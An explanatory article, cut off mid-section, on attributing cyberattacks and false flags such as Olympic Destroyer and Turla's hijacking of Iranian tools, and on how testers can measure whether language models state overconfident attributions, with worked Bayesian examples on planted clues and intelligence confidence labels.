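# Overconfidence of language models when attributing ambiguous and false-flag cyberattacks

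## How cyberattacks are attributed and where language models come in

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out a cyberattack. Analysts may only link several intrusions to the same unidentified attacker, as a cluster of activity, or they may name the group or state responsible. Analysts at security companies and government agencies record these judgements in threat assessments, where they describe the attack and the attacker and state how confident they are. This work is part of cyber threat intelligence (CTI), the collection and analysis of information about attackers, their tools and their campaigns.

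Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft some assessments of who carried out a cyberattack, including the statement of how confident the writer is. Human analysts also find it hard to judge how confident to be, because the evidence may be thin or contradictory, or several reports may all repeat one source. In a false flag, the attacker plants or imitates clues so that someone else is blamed.

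### Three levels of attribution

In the standard account, *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels, and object to treating it as a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. At the tactical level, analysts examine technical traces to learn how the attack worked. At the operational level, they study the campaign as a whole and profile the people running it. At the strategic level, they ask which organisation or government is responsible and why it acted.

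The attacks on Poland's energy sector on 29 December 2025 illustrate these levels. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large heat and power plant. On the tactical level, the intruders at the plant had obtained privileged accounts and tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, but security software blocked it. On the operational level, the same wiper appeared at the manufacturing company that day, which links the two attacks. On the strategic level, investigators need to determine whether a state service ordered them, and which one, but the files on the plant's computers don't directly show this.

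Uncertainty usually grows as analysts move from technical questions to strategic ones. Forensic traces can establish how an intruder got in, but analysts have to infer the motive by forming and testing hypotheses. Rid and Buchanan warn that a mass of technical detail does not make the strategic answer more certain, and this applies to any reader of a long case file, human or machine. A wider range of sources helps more. When spies broke into American defence and research networks in the late 1990s, in the case called Moonlight Maze, investigators combined the digital traces with signals intelligence, human sources and even overhead images of suspect buildings before they attributed the intrusions to the Russian government. A language model that reads public reports has none of these additional sources.

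*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* uses a related scheme that separates attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible. Which one matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. For example, a network administrator who wants to block a server only needs to identify the machine.

### The kinds of evidence

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, investigators start with the features of the attack, then look for the infrastructure behind it, and combine both with outside reports and analysis of intent. The evidence falls into roughly six kinds. The examples below are from Rid and Buchanan, except the two from Poland.

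- Victims: the Slovak security company ESET, which analysed the Polish wiper, counted the choice of an energy company as a point in favour of Sandworm, a Russian group with a long record of attacking that sector.
- Aims: the code of one espionage operation, which researchers exposed in 2014, contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".
- Methods: according to a US indictment of five Chinese officers, their malware called home only during Shanghai business hours, with a break for lunch.
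- Tools: Stuxnet and Duqu, two unusually complex pieces of malware, shared key modules that were not in wide circulation, and researchers were reasonably certain that they had the same authors.
- Infrastructure: the hijacked servers and routers in the Polish attack, and the traffic between them, overlapped heavily with those of a known cluster of activity.
- Identity traces: a researcher at the company CrowdStrike followed the online handle "cpyy" to a named man, and then through his photo album to a Shanghai building that housed a unit of the Chinese army.

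Much of the technical evidence reaches the analyst as indicators, which are traces such as a file fingerprint, a domain or an internet address. Indicators are easy to list and match against a database, which is partly why automated systems handle them well, but it is less clear how far they identify anyone. Specialists disagree even about richer kinds of evidence. Rid and Buchanan found CrowdStrike's chain of evidence convincing, but staff at two other leading firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online personas.

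### Four ways the author can be unclear

Planted clues are the best-known difficulty in attributing cyberattacks. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, the malware that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics, forged a trace that pointed to a North Korean group. Imitating another group well used to take considerable skill and money. Joe Saunders, who runs RunSafe Security, says in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* that AI can now help attackers copy another group's style, language or infrastructure.

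Shared or stolen tools can mislead analysts even when nobody intends to deceive them. Some suppliers provide the same software to several hacking groups, and some code is so common that it no longer distinguishes one intruder from another. The attackers in Poland, for example, tried to download Rubeus and rsocx, which are both publicly available, so finding either program is very weak evidence of who the attacker was.

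Evidence may also be missing, sometimes permanently. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed in August that the December campaign had another target, a smaller plant that heats 50,000 people's homes. Investigators needed more than three months to work out how the attackers had got in. They traced the intrusion to an industrial controller with a built-in cellular modem, but the device was damaged and a forensic laboratory recovered no data from it, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. An assessment made in January could not have taken any of this into account.

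Published reports can also conflict. The Hacker News (2026) compared the two published attributions of the Polish attack. CERT Polska attributed the attack to the cluster Static Tundra, which analysts link to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to Sandworm, which is commonly identified with a unit of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska relied mainly on infrastructure, and ESET mainly on the wiper, the way the attackers deployed it and the choice of victim.

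The reports may not contradict each other. ESET attributed only the data-wiping part of the operation. It said that it could not see how the attackers first got in and that another group might have done the preparatory work before handing over. It had seen such a hand-over in Ukraine in 2025. Both named groups are linked to the Russian state, so a reader could reasonably be surer of the country than of the group. This reverses the usual pattern, in which certainty falls as the question becomes more political. A confidence figure would therefore be close to useless here unless it were tied to a specific claim.

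### Who acts on the name

Kuehn (2023) notes that security companies attribute attacks to help customers build better defences and, in some cases, recover money from insurers. After attributing an attack, states can prosecute, impose sanctions or take diplomatic measures, though they often choose not to name anyone in public.

Naming the wrong attacker does damage at each of these points. In *Threat Attribution Framework*, written for the security company Trend Micro, Hilt lists preparation for the wrong opponent, distorted priorities and inappropriate responses as consequences for defenders. The consequences are more serious for a government, because poor attribution damages its credibility and may lead it to respond against a party that did nothing. Rid and Buchanan give a hypothetical case in which Saudi investigators discover that a few local Shia activists attacked the national oil company,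 and then assume without evidence that Iran ordered the attack. The technical finding would be correct, and the only error would be linking the operators to a state.

### What analysts ask of a language model

AI is widely used in threat intelligence, mostly for clerical work. SANS Institute's *91% of CISOs Value Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026; a CISO is an organisation's head of information security) summarises a survey of 401 security professionals run from November 2025 to January 2026. In the survey, 45% of organisations used AI in their threat intelligence programmes. Another 32% planned to, according to the *2026 SANS CTI Survey Report* (2026) by SOCRadar, a sponsor of the survey. SOCRadar lists summarising and report writing as the most common uses, at 56%. Respondents insisted on human oversight for high-stakes decisions.

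*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from interviews with 25 practitioners in the security operations centres of 17 organisations. Most valued models for writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as analysing an incident. They worried that colleagues would rely too heavily on the output and miss real attacks. The interviews began in January 2025, so some of these opinions concern models that are now well out of date.

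Writing up a judgement is close to making one, however, and some users have had models make judgements too. In April 2026 Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quoted the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, as expecting AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They would help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while people would keep the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of model-based security agents, treats attack attribution as a separate task and cites seven works on it.

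Research has not kept up with this. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found plenty of work on collection and analysis, but little on verification, reporting and decision support, the stages where a statement of confidence matters. The Journal of Accountancy reported that in another SANS survey, on AI in cybersecurity generally, two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misled them at least once.

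*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on tasks drawn from the daily work of Microsoft's threat intelligence analysts. The analysts first decide which incoming articles deserve attention. They then search for further material on the incident and draft a report, which they expand as new evidence comes in. In the drafting stage, a model must extract indicators, label the attacker's techniques, explain the root cause and write a profile of the attacker.

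The end product might read like this invented example, about an invented group:

> In early March an intruder used a contractor's stolen password to enter the office network of a regional water utility and copied drawings of two pumping stations. The remote-access tool matches one that the group Slate Heron used in two earlier intrusions. One of the three control servers appears in a vendor's report on the same group. We judge with high confidence that Slate Heron carried out the intrusion (90% likely), probably on behalf of a state intelligence service.

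Almost everything that matters in the paragraph is in its last sentence. The 90% is a likelihood, meaning how probable the judgement is, while "high confidence" refers to analytic confidence, meaning how good the sources and reasoning are. Both rest on two clues. If the vendor linked the server to Slate Heron only because it was running the same tool, the two clues are really one, and that one is weak if the tool has leaked. The choice of victim is the only evidence in the paragraph that bears on whether a state intelligence service was involved. ESET, by contrast, gave the factors for and against Sandworm in its assessment of the Polish wiper, said what it could not see, and limited its claim to one part of the attack.

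### Calibration and overconfidence

A model's stated confidence is the number, label or phrase it gives for how sure it is. The usual check is to compare it with results. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the judgements are correct. For example, a well-calibrated analyst is right about nine times in ten when putting an attribution at 90%.

Suppose a model names an attacker in ten cases, states 90% confidence each time and is right in six. It is overconfident, because its stated confidence is 30 percentage points higher than its 60% accuracy. Ten cases is a small sample, but a perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer right in only about one in 78 such sets. Eight correct answers would not be enough to show overconfidence, since a calibrated model gets eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

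A model can be well calibrated without having weighed the evidence in each case. For example, a model that gives 70% confidence to its attributions in twenty case files, ten with strong evidence and ten with thin evidence, is well calibrated overall if fourteen of them are correct, even though its confidence doesn't reflect the difference in evidence.

| Case files | Stated confidence | Correct names | Error in stated confidence |
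|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with strong evidence | 70% | 9 of 10 | 20 points too low |
| Ten with thin evidence | 70% | 5 of 10 | 20 points too high |
| All twenty | 70% | 14 of 20 | none |

Over the whole set of twenty cases, the model is perfectly calibrated because calibration compares averages and the two errors cancel. A weather forecaster who knows that it rains on three days in ten can achieve the same thing by announcing a 30% chance of rain every morning, without considering that day's conditions. But a minister or network defender reads an assessment of a single case, and the good average doesn't help them if the evidence in that case is thin.

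A different test catches this fault. The tester prepares a case family, which is a set of versions of one incident that differ only in the evidence given. Before questioning a model, the tester works out each version's supported probability, which is the probability that the evidence shown justifies. Suppose that in the water utility case, the full file supports 80% for Slate Heron, and the file without the server match supports 55%. A model that answers 90% for both is overconfident by 10 points on the first and 35 on the second, even if Slate Heron did it. Its evidence sensitivity, which is how far its stated confidence moves compared with how far it should move, is zero, because its confidence stayed at 90% when it should have fallen by 25 points.

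## How much a clue is worth when it may have been planted

To work out a supported probability, testers must first decide how much weight to give each clue. For most clues, that depends mainly on how often other attackers leave the same trace by coincidence. When an attacker may have planted the clue, testers must also consider forgery, because a forged trace can match the wrong group perfectly. The investigation of Olympic Destroyer is a well-documented example in which the level of confidence supported by the evidence changed several times.

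### Olympic Destroyer, 2018 to 2020

On 9 February 2018, attackers released the data-wiping malware Olympic Destroyer on computers serving the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), the attack shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi before the opening ceremony and took the Games' website offline, so visitors could not print tickets. Within days, different research teams had blamed Russia, China and North Korea.

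Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) gathered the early code comparisons on 14 February. Researchers at Intezer had found code fragments shared with APT3, APT10 and APT12, three groups that analysts associate with China. Recorded Future's analysts found small similarities with the malware of Lazarus, a North Korean group. They warned that anyone who accepts weak enough similarities can build a coherent story about any of several countries, and that the odd mixture might itself be a false flag. At that point, the public evidence did not justify giving any single group more than a 50% chance of being responsible.

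Later that month Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence team, listed several suspects and weighed the clues for each. The malware looked for a file called evtchk.txt, a name similar to those in Lazarus's bank-robbing malware, which Talos considered a weak clue. A stronger clue was that it wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as Lazarus's wiper did. But other researchers had already published both details, so anyone could have copied them.

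The Chinese leads had similar problems. Olympic Destroyer shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool of APT3, but APT3 had built that tool from Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download. A function for generating encryption keys was more distinctive, since Intezer had seen it only in APT10's malware. Talos also noted that Olympic Destroyer spread and handled stolen passwords in ways similar to NotPetya, the destructive malware of June 2017. The malware also contained four data structures from a publicly available exploit but never used them, and Talos thought they were probably bait.

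Talos named nobody, which was right given the evidence it had. There was now good reason to suspect that clues had been planted, but the evidence still did not support giving any group a better than even chance of being responsible.

Kaspersky's researchers already had a much more striking clue, which they had found on 13 February and held back. Microsoft's standard tools for building Windows programs write a hidden list, called the Rich header, into each file. It records which compiler tools were used and how many components each produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was identical to the one in malware from Bluenoroff, a subgroup of Lazarus. Kaspersky called this a 100% match and found that the header matched no other file it knew of, clean or malicious.

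Kaspersky's two accounts of what happened next differ slightly. According to the press release, the researchers tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible, and went back to the header only after noticing that the motive and some of the methods did not fit. According to *The devil's in the Rich header*, the technical article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, they suspected a false flag from the beginning.

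They then proved that the header was forged. It indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's tools, but the program referred to a Windows library that did not exist when that version came out, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. No standard build could have produced this combination. When the researchers built a nearly identical program with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. They also found another copy of the wiper, uploaded from France on the day of the attack, with a header that looked genuine. If that copy's timestamp is correct, the attackers compiled it less than two hours after hitting the hotels in Pyeongchang, and Kaspersky thinks they forgot to add the fake header in their hurry.

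By 9 March, the public evidence made it nearly certain that somebody had forged the header. It also made Lazarus a less likely culprit than it had seemed before anyone noticed the match, but it did not identify the forger. Kaspersky pointed out that the attackers had used the same virtual private network and hosting company as Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. But both were commercial services with many other customers, and Kaspersky called the attribution an open question.

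The US and UK governments officially attributed Olympic Destroyer to Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, on 19 October 2020. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) announced an indictment of six of the unit's officers. It accused two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, of developing components of the malware. No court has tested these charges. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) added that the unit had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had high confidence that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible.

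Unit 74455 is the group that researchers call Sandworm. Sofacy is not among the nine names that the UK government lists for it, so Kaspersky's tentative lead pointed to the right country but probably the wrong group. The UK had already blamed the GRU for NotPetya in February 2018, so the real culprit was among Talos's suspects from the start. A reader in October 2020 could reasonably be very confident in the attribution, but mainly because two governments with access to secret intelligence had made it. The malware itself was no stronger evidence than it had been in March 2018. A model that reads only the evidence from February 2018 and answers "Russia, 95%" names the right country but is far too confident.

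### The value of a single clue

On the day Kaspersky's match was discovered, a careful reader should have weighed it by how probable the clue was under each explanation.

If the suspect carried out the attack, the clue appears with some probability, since even a careless group does not leave the same trace every time. If someone else did it, the clue can be there for either of two reasons. They may have planted it, which happens with the planting probability, f. If they did not, which has probability 1 − f, the trace may still match by chance, with probability c. Altogether, the probability of finding the clue when the suspect is innocent is f + (1 − f)c. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the clue is if the suspect did it than if someone else did, is therefore:

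**likelihood ratio = P(clue | suspect) / (f + (1 − f)c)**

The analyst also needs a prior, which is the probability, before considering the clue, that the suspect was responsible. Suppose the choice of victim and the timing give a prior of 0.30, which is odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.43. Suppose also that the suspect leaves this trace in 60% of its attacks and that 1% of other attackers would match it by chance.

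If planting is impossible (f = 0), the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.01 = 60. Multiplying the prior odds by 60 gives odds of 25.7, which convert to a supported probability of 25.7 / 26.7, or 0.96. With a planting probability of f = 0.10, the denominator of the likelihood ratio grows from 0.01 to 0.109, so the ratio drops to 5.5 and the supported probability to 0.70. At f = 0.30, the ratio is just under 2 and the supported probability is 0.46.

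The ratio cannot exceed 1/f, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least f. With f = 0.10, no clue can multiply the odds by more than ten, no matter how rare it is. In the example, the limit is six because the suspect leaves the trace only 60% of the time. The supported probability therefore cannot rise above 0.72, even if c is one in a billion.

This is why the 100% match was worth much less than it seemed. No other known file had the same header, which shows that c was tiny but has no bearing on f. With the other invented numbers unchanged, a reader who ignored planting would have been almost certain of Lazarus, while one who allowed a 10% chance of it would have put the probability at 0.72. Kaspersky's proof of the forgery changed the calculation again. Suppose Lazarus would copy its own old header into a new program one time in a hundred, perhaps as a double bluff,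 while another attacker would do so one time in ten. The likelihood ratio is 0.01 / 0.10, and the probability of Lazarus falls from the original 0.30 to 0.04.

Laboratory errors pose a similar problem in forensic science. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken argue in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* that even a small chance of a false positive can greatly reduce the value of a match. For example, one unrelated person in a billion may share a DNA profile, but if the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in a thousand comparisons, a reported match can multiply the odds that the suspect is the source by only about a thousand. Planted evidence is a worse problem than accidental error because an attacker will choose the traces that analysts trust most.

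### How few behaviours belong to one group

The chance of a coincidental match, c, is also a problem because most of what hackers do is not distinctive. In *Kitten or Panda?*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2026) examined how many hacking groups have any behaviour that no other group shares, using ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of such groups and their methods, and Malpedia, a reference collection on malware.

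*From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025), the paper's earlier version, found that only 34% of the groups in ATT&CK had a technique that no other group used. Software was more distinctive in ATT&CK, where 73% of groups used at least one program that no other group did, but in Malpedia the figure was 24%. Even after the researchers added more data to the profiles, 64% of groups had no behaviour specific to them.

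If 30% of other attackers use the same technique, c is 0.30, and in the example above the clue raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.46, even if nobody could have planted it. A rare clue with a planting probability of 0.30 raises it by almost exactly the same amount. The possibility of planting reduces the value of rare clues most, because common clues are already weak evidence.

A clue that matches only one group in a catalogue is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Vendors, the security companies that publish most reports on attackers, each see only part of what a group does. *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,308 public threat reports from the past two decades. For the 100 groups that appear most often, it counted the details on record, such as the countries and sectors attacked and the techniques used. For half of these groups, even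 the vendor with the best coverage had reported less than 30% of the details. A function that one company has "only ever seen" in APT10's malware may well exist in other malware that it has never examined.

### Why another matching clue can lower the probability

Analysts often feel more confident when several clues agree. Suppose that in the example they find a second clue, which the suspect also leaves 60% of the time, independently of the first, and that c is again 0.01. Suppose also that an impostor who planted the first clue would always plant the second, as someone imitating Lazarus might copy both its file names and its wiping routine.

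With f = 0.10, each clue on its own has a likelihood ratio of 5.5. An analyst who treats the two clues as independent multiplies 5.5 by 5.5, gets about 30, and arrives at a probability of 0.93 that the suspect did it. This is wrong because a single decision to plant evidence would produce both clues. If someone else did it, the probability of finding both is f + (1 − f)c², which is 0.10009. If the suspect did it, the probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore 3.6, which supports a probability of 0.61.

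The second match lowers the probability that the real group was responsible from 0.70 to 0.61. The first clue had already made coincidence unlikely, so the second could do little more to rule it out. The main remaining explanations are the real group, which leaves both traces only 36% of the time, and an impostor, who always leaves both. Each additional match of this kind makes the impostor more likely relative to the real group. With five such clues, the probability that the real group was responsible is 0.25, lower than before the analysts had found anything.

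| Planting probability f | One clue | Two clues, wrongly treated as independent | Two clues, calculated jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.997 | 0.94 |
| 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.34 |

The drop depends on the assumptions. In this example, the extra clue still helps slightly if f is below about 1.5%. It also helps if the real group nearly always leaves both traces together. Most importantly, the extra clue helps if an impostor would find it hard to fake. If someone who planted the first clue could fake the extra one only one time in ten, the joint calculation gives 0.93. Analysts should therefore look for clues that would require a different kind of forgery, since more traces from the same file add little.

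*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) derives a related result for police line-ups. In its model, witnesses usually make independent mistakes, but there is a small chance that the whole line-up is biased and nearly everyone will pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased this way and the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%. Even if the rate is only one in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. As more witnesses agree, the probability eventually drifts back towards its starting point, because the bias affects guilty and innocent suspects equally. Planted clues can push the probability that a group is responsible below its starting point, because an impostor may reproduce the group's habits more faithfully than the group does.

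### When several reports repeat one clue

Multiplying likelihood ratios causes the same error when several reports repeat one clue. Suppose one vendor publishes the clue from the example, with f = 0.10, and two others mention it. A reader who treats these as three independent confirmations applies the ratio of 5.5 three times and reaches 0.99, although the evidence still supports only 0.70. Language models may make this mistake too, and researchers have tested how models count repeated sources.

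In the Olympic Destroyer case, Recorded Future and Talos both discussed code shared with APT3 and APT10, and both credited Intezer. Someone who collected all three companies' reports would find the Chinese lead three times but have only one source for it. The Lazarus lead was different, because several teams examined the code independently. Their agreement could confirm that the resemblance existed and guard against one analyst's mistakes, but it didn't protect against a forgery, because they were all examining the same malware.

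It is unclear how often vendors repeat each other. Suarez-Roman and colleagues compared what pairs of vendors had reported about the same groups and found little overlap. On average, both vendors had 1.3% of the pair's combined information across all vendors, and 23.4% among the 30 vendors with the most reports. A few pairs exceeded 75%, which the researchers thought was probably because the vendors saw the same threats. The study did not trace who had copied from whom. It gives no reason to assume that vendors who agree are usually repeating each other, but overlap varies enough between pairs that a tester has to check whether they are.

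Famous incidents need the most care because many companies write about them. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) removed duplicate reports before counting how often attackers used each technique. Its method was to pair reports that named at least one group or piece of malware in common, compare their publication dates, and read the possible duplicates. Two reports on malware called WellMail, for example, turned out to describe the same attack. The same procedure works for a test case if the tester also traces each claim back to whoever first observed it.

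### What to do when nobody knows f

One objection is that nobody knows how likely a clue is to have been planted. No reliable count of false flags exists, and any count would be too low because the successful ones remain attributed to the wrong attacker. Analysts know about Olympic Destroyer, and about WhisperGate, a wiper that posed as ransomware in Ukraine in 2022, only because their disguises failed.

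The objection is correct, but leaving f out of the calculation sets it to zero, the one value these cases rule out. A tester can instead give a range for f and check whether the conclusion holds across it. In the single-clue example, as the planting probability f rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the supported probability falls from 0.81 to 0.55. A tester who needs one figure and considers both ends equally likely should average the two values of f before calculating the probability, which gives an f of 0.125 and a supported probability of 0.66.

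The same calculation can also show how low f must be to justify a model's answer. In the example, f would have to be below about 1.9% for an answer of 90%, and below about 0.4% for 95%. A tester who does not know f may still be quite sure that it is above the relevant limit, for instance when the attacker is a capable state with an obvious reason to hide. If it is, the model is overconfident, whatever the exact value of f.

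The range should depend on what an impostor would need to fake the clue. The figures below use the same prior and other numbers as the example. The values of f are unmeasured assumptions, chosen to show the differences.

| Clue | What an impostor needs | Assumed f | Supported probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file name or piece of code from a published report | The report | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.81 to 0.46 |
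| A matching Rich header | A sample of the group's malware and knowledge of the format | 0.02 to 0.15 | 0.90 to 0.62 |
| Use of the group's private encryption keys | Access to the group's own systems or files | 0.001 to 0.02 | 0.96 to 0.90 |

Attackers may forge a trace that analysts have never used before, so its novelty doesn't justify a low f. As far as Kaspersky knew, no one had previously used the Rich header for attribution, but the attackers planted one anyway, expecting that somebody would look. Copying the header was easy. Making the rest of the program consistent with it would have been harder, and they didn't do it. A clue that has been checked against the rest of the program and found consistent therefore deserves a lower f than one that nobody has examined.

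The value of f also depends on the suspect, because a false flag has to point to a specific group. If impostors plant clues in 20% of attacks and frame Lazarus in a quarter of those, f for a clue against Lazarus is 0.05. Well-documented groups with a bad reputation are easier to imitate and more believable as culprits, so f should be higher for them than for obscure groups.

This reasoning does not let a guilty state dismiss all evidence as planted. With a planting probability of 0.10, a good clue can still raise the probability that the state was responsible from 0.30 to 0.70. To argue for a much higher planting probability, the state would have to explain who could have forged the clue and how. Overconfident attributions help a guilty state more, because it can point to them when they prove wrong. Talos noted that each mistaken attribution gives attackers something to hide behind.

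AI may be raising f, if Joe Saunders of RunSafe Security is right that it makes imitation easier. Sherrod DeGrippo, who leads threat intelligence at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, told IT Brew only that attribution may be getting slightly harder and could need new methods. Both work for companies that sell security products, and neither offered measurements. Any effect should be greatest for clues that a model can readily produce, such as text and code, and smaller for private keys, which an impostor still has to steal. An increase in f from 0.03 to 0.10 would lower the supported probability in the example from 0.87 to 0.70.

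### Hijacked tools and servers

Theft of this kind has happened. NCSC's *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), an advisory produced with the US National Security Agency, describes how Turla, a group the agencies suspect is based in Russia, took over Iranian hackers' tools and infrastructure. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* called this the first publicly known case of one state-backed group hijacking another's attack infrastructure.

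Turla broke into the Iranian group's own systems and copied files, lists of active victims, passwords and the code needed to build the tools. It used the Iranians' control panels to send its own malware to their victims. It also searched in at least 35 countries for backdoors (hidden entry points) on computers the Iranians had compromised. The agencies concluded that the Iranian hackers were almost certainly unaware of this.

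In Olympic Destroyer, careful examination exposed the crucial clue as a fake. In the Turla case the tools, keys and servers were all genuine, so the same kind of examination would have confirmed that they were Iranian without revealing that Turla was using them. This evidence could mislead investigators even if Turla did not intend Iran to take the blame. RFE/RL described the Russians as pretending to be Iranian, but the advisory says only that they were pursuing their own intelligence requirements.

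The formula still applies if f includes the chance that someone else was operating the suspect's real equipment. That chance is usually small, since few groups could do what Turla did. But one successful break-in supplies the malware, the keys and the servers together, so the difficulty of forging each clue separately no longer offers much protection. An analyst who multiplied the likelihood ratios for these clues would repeat the error in the two-clue example, even if each clue looked almost impossible to fake.

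Evidence about who was operating the Iranian tools exposed Turla. Some connections to the tools came from servers associated with Turla, and some victims also had Snake, Turla's own malware, on their machines. Investigators also recovered a log from one victim showing that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for the backdoors, which the people who had installed them would have had little reason to do.

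The NCSC published its first advisory on Turla's use of two of the tools, Neuron and Nautilus, in November 2017, almost two years before it announced that the tools were very likely Iranian. On some victims' systems, the tool was first installed from an IP address linked to the Iranian group and later used from servers linked to Turla. An assessment of such an intrusion needs separate probabilities for who made the tool, who installed it and who was using it when the data left the network.

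## What low, moderate and high confidence should mean

A probability shows how likely it is that a suspect carried out an attack, but not how good the evidence behind the figure is. A 70% estimate looks the same whether it rests on one file header or months of investigation. Intelligence agencies and security companies therefore often add a confidence label, usually low, moderate or high. They rarely define these labels and don't all mean the same thing by them.

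### Likelihood and analytic confidence

American intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. The version in force is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later technical amendments. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood must choose from two sets of seven terms, each with a fixed range:

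| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so a probability of exactly 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". Anyone comparing a model's words with numbers has to decide beforehand how to treat such cases.

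Analytic confidence is separate from likelihood. Under ICD 203, it can depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well the analyst understands the topic. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two. The British statement on Olympic Destroyer, which expressed "high confidence" that a Russian unit was "almost certainly" responsible, would break this rule. So would the invented assessment of the water utility, which combines "high confidence" with "90% likely".

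Leaving out the likelihood is no better. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* cites an American intelligence estimate in which analysts judged "with high confidence" that Iran could not produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015, but didn't say how likely this was. A reader cannot tell whether the analysts thought they had a 1% or a 20% chance of being wrong.

ICD 203 does not define low, moderate and high confidence. ODNI has published definitions in notes to individual assessments, including its January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. In short, they are:

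- High confidence: the judgement rests on high-quality information from several sources, though it may still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence: the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but its quality or corroboration is not good enough for a higher level.
- Low confidence: the information is of doubtful credibility, or too fragmentary or poorly corroborated to support solid conclusions, or the sources themselves are questionable.

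These definitions leave room for disagreement. In the 2017 assessment, the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that the Russian government had tried to improve Donald Trump's chances of election, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence.

A National Intelligence University paper (2024), written in 2019, found that most agencies used the same three labels but different criteria for them. All of them gave the most weight to source quality, and only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the possibility of deception. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The possibility of deception is the most important of these criteria for attributing cyberattacks, because an analyst who ignores it could place high confidence in a planted clue that several excellent sources have confirmed.

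### The strength and the weight of evidence

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished between the strength and the weight of evidence. Strength is how clearly the evidence points to a conclusion if taken at face value, and weight is how trustworthy it is. In a letter of recommendation, for example, strength is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and weight depends on how well the writer knows the candidate.

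In one of their experiments, participants were told that a coin landed on one side three times out of five when spun, but not which side. They saw the results of several spins and stated how confident they were that the coin favoured heads. Three heads in three spins and ten heads in seventeen are equally good evidence. Both have three more heads than tails, so the odds in favour of heads are (0.6 / 0.4)³, or 3.4, which is a probability of 77%. But participants were much more confident after three heads in three spins.

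They were following the proportion of heads (the strength of the evidence) and paying too little attention to the number of spins (its weight). Griffin and Tversky suggested that people start from the strength and adjust too little for the weight. This makes them overconfident when the evidence is strong but scarce, and underconfident when it is weak but plentiful.

The 100% match between Olympic Destroyer and North Korean malware was striking but carried little weight, because an impostor could easily have copied the header. A partial overlap in servers that several companies have observed over many years is less striking but carries more weight, and analysts may undervalue it. A likelihood should take into account both how striking the evidence is and how much weight it carries, while a confidence label mainly describes the weight.

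### How vendors grade evidence

Intelligence analysts often record the weight of a report on the Admiralty scale, which has a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. Unit 42 at Palo Alto Networks uses this version:

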